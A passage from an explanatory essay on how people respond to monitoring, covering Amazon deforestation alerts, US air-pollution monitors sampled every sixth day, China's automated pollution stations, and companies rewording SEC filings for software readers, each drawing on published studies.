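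Clearings may have become smaller because large landowners split them up, or because the alerts stopped large clearings while small farmers carried on as before. Assunção and colleagues tested these explanations on about 71,000 registered properties in Mato Grosso and Pará. If large landowners had switched to smaller patches, their share of all clearing should have stayed about the same. In Mato Grosso it did, at about 70%. In Pará, large properties' share of clearing fell from 60% to about 40%, while small properties' share rose from 15% to about 40%. Small farmers in Pará were already clearing mostly patches of less than 25 hectares in 2002, so the alerts had little effect on them.

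The Mato Grosso result is consistent with avoidance but does not prove it. An owner who used to clear a 100-hectare patch and a 10-hectare patch each year might give up the larger one for fear of a fine. The average patch would then shrink, although the owner had hidden nothing. If owners of all sizes did the same, large properties' share of the clearing could stay at 70%. The published version of the study, *Property-level assessment of change in forest clearing patterns* (Pessoa, Gandour and colleagues, 2017), describes its evidence of avoidance as "suggestive — albeit not causal".

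Börner, Kis-Katos and colleagues, in *Post-Crackdown Effectiveness of Field-Based Forest Law Enforcement in the Brazilian Amazon*, looked for avoidance around more than 15,000 inspections in 2009 and 2010. They compared inspected 10-by-10-kilometre squares with similar uninspected ones. Inspections reduced clearing by about 14% on average. Where inspectors were following up illegal clearing, the whole reduction came from patches over 20 hectares, with no clear change in smaller ones. Small clearings increased by another measure, but the overall results on patch size were inconclusive. Owners in the uninspected squares also faced the 25-hectare limit and may have split their clearings too, so the comparison can test how inspections affect patch size but not how the limit does.

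### How much clearing moved out of sight?

Brazil publishes an annual forest map called PRODES. In 2008 the government began using it for enforcement, for example by restricting credit in districts with heavy clearing. The published map leaves out cleared patches smaller than 6.25 hectares and does not cover dry forest or forest that has grown back after being cleared.

Richards, Arima and colleagues (2016), in *Are Brazil’s Deforesters Avoiding Detection?*, compared deforestation in PRODES with deforestation in an independent satellite dataset. From 2002 to 2008, PRODES showed about 19,000 square kilometres a year and the other dataset about 20,000. From 2009 to 2013, PRODES showed about 5,000 a year and the other dataset about 10,000. The researchers estimate that PRODES missed nearly 9,000 square kilometres because landowners had a reason to avoid it. The gap was widest in areas where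 many large landowners had probably hired mapping experts to register their land, and so could have learned which forest PRODES covered.

In the PRODES data, deforestation fell from 12,000 square kilometres in 2008 to about 5,000 a year afterwards. The 9,000 square kilometres over five years averages 1,800 a year, so avoidance would explain about a quarter of that fall. Leah VanWey, one of the researchers, told Brown University (2016) that enforcement had been "incredibly effective in protecting primary forest".

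Even this estimate is disputed. *Are Brazil deforesters avoiding detection?* (Bustamante, Valeriano and colleagues, 2017), written partly by staff of the institute behind PRODES, called the analysis biased and not very robust. In *Enforcement Evasion Highlights Need for Better Satellite‐Based Forest Governance* (Richards, Cohn and colleagues, 2017), the original researchers replied that PRODES was capturing a declining share of deforestation. But that share would also decline if owners cleared less of the monitored forest and kept clearing other land at the same rate. The 2016 paper reports that clearing in dry and riverside areas stayed steady throughout. Forest loss in the independent dataset also rose sharply in 2010 and 2012, when there were many fires, so some of the gap may be fire damage rather than deliberate clearing.

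Splitting a clearing into small patches may only delay detection. *Identification of Deforestation Areas in the Amazon Rainforest Using Change Detection Models* (2025) points out that several years of small clearings can appear on the PRODES map all at once, when a small addition takes the total past 6.25 hectares. This happens only if the patches are next to each other.

### Did the alerts save forest?

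DETER can't issue alerts for areas under cloud, so fewer officers go there. *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019) used differences in cloud cover to estimate that halving monitoring and enforcement would raise clearing by 44%. It found no sign that enforcement pushed clearing into neighbouring areas. Annual PRODES figures include patches of 10 or 20 hectares, so they would still count clearings that owners had split up to avoid DETER. The estimate is therefore good evidence that enforcement reduced clearing, though it leaves out any clearing that PRODES also misses.

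The 44% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. *Randomization Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects in Short Panels with Autoregressive Instruments* (Picchetti, 2026) shows why an estimate based on clouds can be hard to interpret. If districts that are cloudy one year tend to be cloudy the next, the method mixes the effects of this year's enforcement with those of earlier years.

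Ferreira estimates that the alerts alone saved about 450 square kilometres of forest a year, equal to roughly 6% of annual clearing. An alert nearly doubled the chance of an inspection, and the share of cleared land that received an alert in the same year rose from about 10% in 2011 to more than 40% in 2020, as images became sharper and technicians did better work. Farmers also used fire more where inspections were more likely, which Ferreira interprets as a possible attempt to escape punishment. But fire also made an alert more likely, so it would be a poor way to hide from DETER. Some farmers may have wanted to finish before inspectors arrived.

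### Cleaner air one day in six

US counties that exceed federal limits on particle pollution face stricter rules for their factories and can lose highway funding. Many monitoring sites sample the air only every sixth day, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013.

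Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap was more than 7% when the county's average for fine particles in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and there was no detectable gap when recent pollution had been far below the limit. A 7% gap throughout the three-year averaging period would let a county with 16 micrograms on unmonitored days record just under 15 and pass. Like a business that bunches at a tax threshold, the county would look compliant because of how it responded to the measurement.

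The six-day cycle makes other explanations for the gap less likely, because it falls on every day of the week equally often and there is no obvious reason for traffic or weather to follow it. Zou found no gap at sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule, but had no legal limit to meet.

The air really was cleaner on monitored days. When monitoring sites closed, pollution rose on the days they would have sampled and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than moving them to other days. But a 1.6% cut on one day in six lowers average pollution by less than 0.3%. The monitors record the full 1.6%, so the improvement looks about six times as large in the official data as it is.

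It is less clear who was responsible. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. That accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to explain the whole gap. Large gaps were more common in places with many wood-product factories, which may find it easier to cut production for a day because they often run below full capacity.

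More frequent sampling would help. At sites that sampled every third day, Zou found a gap in pollution between sampled and unsampled days of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. But daily sampling costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day. Unannounced random dates would also make it impossible for polluters to plan around the schedule, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because random dates are harder to administer.

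The people who run a pollution monitor can also switch it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US monitors and identified 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that appeared to skip samples strategically. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert.

### When China automated its monitors

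Local officials in China used to report pollution figures to the central government, which gave them an opportunity to understate pollution. The government then installed automatic monitors. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities and compared the figures just before and after each switch. Actual pollution should not jump on the day a city changes its equipment, so a sudden jump in the figures suggests a change in measurement or reporting.

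Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particle pollution, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. A city that had been reporting 100 micrograms would now report 135, so the old figures had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, so the false figures had probably led people to protect themselves too little.

Greenstone and colleagues report in an earlier version of their paper that the jump in readings was larger in poorer and more polluted cities. This pattern supports misreporting, because a difference between old and new equipment would not obviously depend on a city's income. But new equipment might read higher even if everyone had been honest, so the pattern can't show how much of the 35% jump came from deliberate misreporting.

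Automation stopped officials from editing pollution data, but that alone did not reduce pollution. *Informed Enforcement* provides stronger evidence of real change. It found that new monitors in China led local governments to take more action against polluting firms and to target it better, and total pollution fell. Accurate measurement can therefore improve behaviour when officials have a reason to act on it.

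Automatic stations are harder to fake than written reports, but cities may since have found another way to influence the readings, through the private firms that operate the stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 study, found that some cities bought other goods or services from the firm that ran their monitors, and that pollution dropped around the time they signed these contracts. A reform increased such purchases where officials were still young enough to be promoted, but not where they were 58 or older.

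### Company reports written for software

Investors increasingly use software to read the reports that US companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to the NBER paper *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, measured machine readership of company filings from the regulator's download records. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day, since few people could read that many. As a second measure, they used the share of a company owned by investors with AI capabilities. Companies that could expect more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process, which helps readers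 without hiding anything from them.

Companies also changed their wording. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, such as "litigation", "restated" and "misstatement". An older general-purpose list from Harvard lacks these words but counts routine accounting words such as "tax" and "cost" as negative. After 2011, companies with many machine readers reduced their use of words on the new list relative to words on the old one. Replacing a word like "litigation" takes little effort and doesn't make a lawsuit any less expensive, so the study provides evidence of gaming rather than of better business conduct.

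If companies had simply had less bad news, negative words from both lists should have become less common, so the comparison between the lists is some evidence against that explanation. It isn't conclusive, because lawsuits and corrected accounts may have become less common as companies recovered from the 2008 financial crisis, while taxes and costs remained. But any such explanation would also have to account for the larger change among companies with more machine readers. The response was stronger among companies that had more to gain from a positive tone, as models of gaming predict.

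Software that only counts words is especially easy to game. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, accounts for context, so replacing "litigation" with "a dispute before the courts" may not improve the score. But Cao and colleagues found that companies with many machine readers also began to score as less negative on BERT after its release. Since BERT is free to download, a company can score its own draft and rewrite it until the result improves, much as Italian businesses could try out figures in Gerico before they filed.
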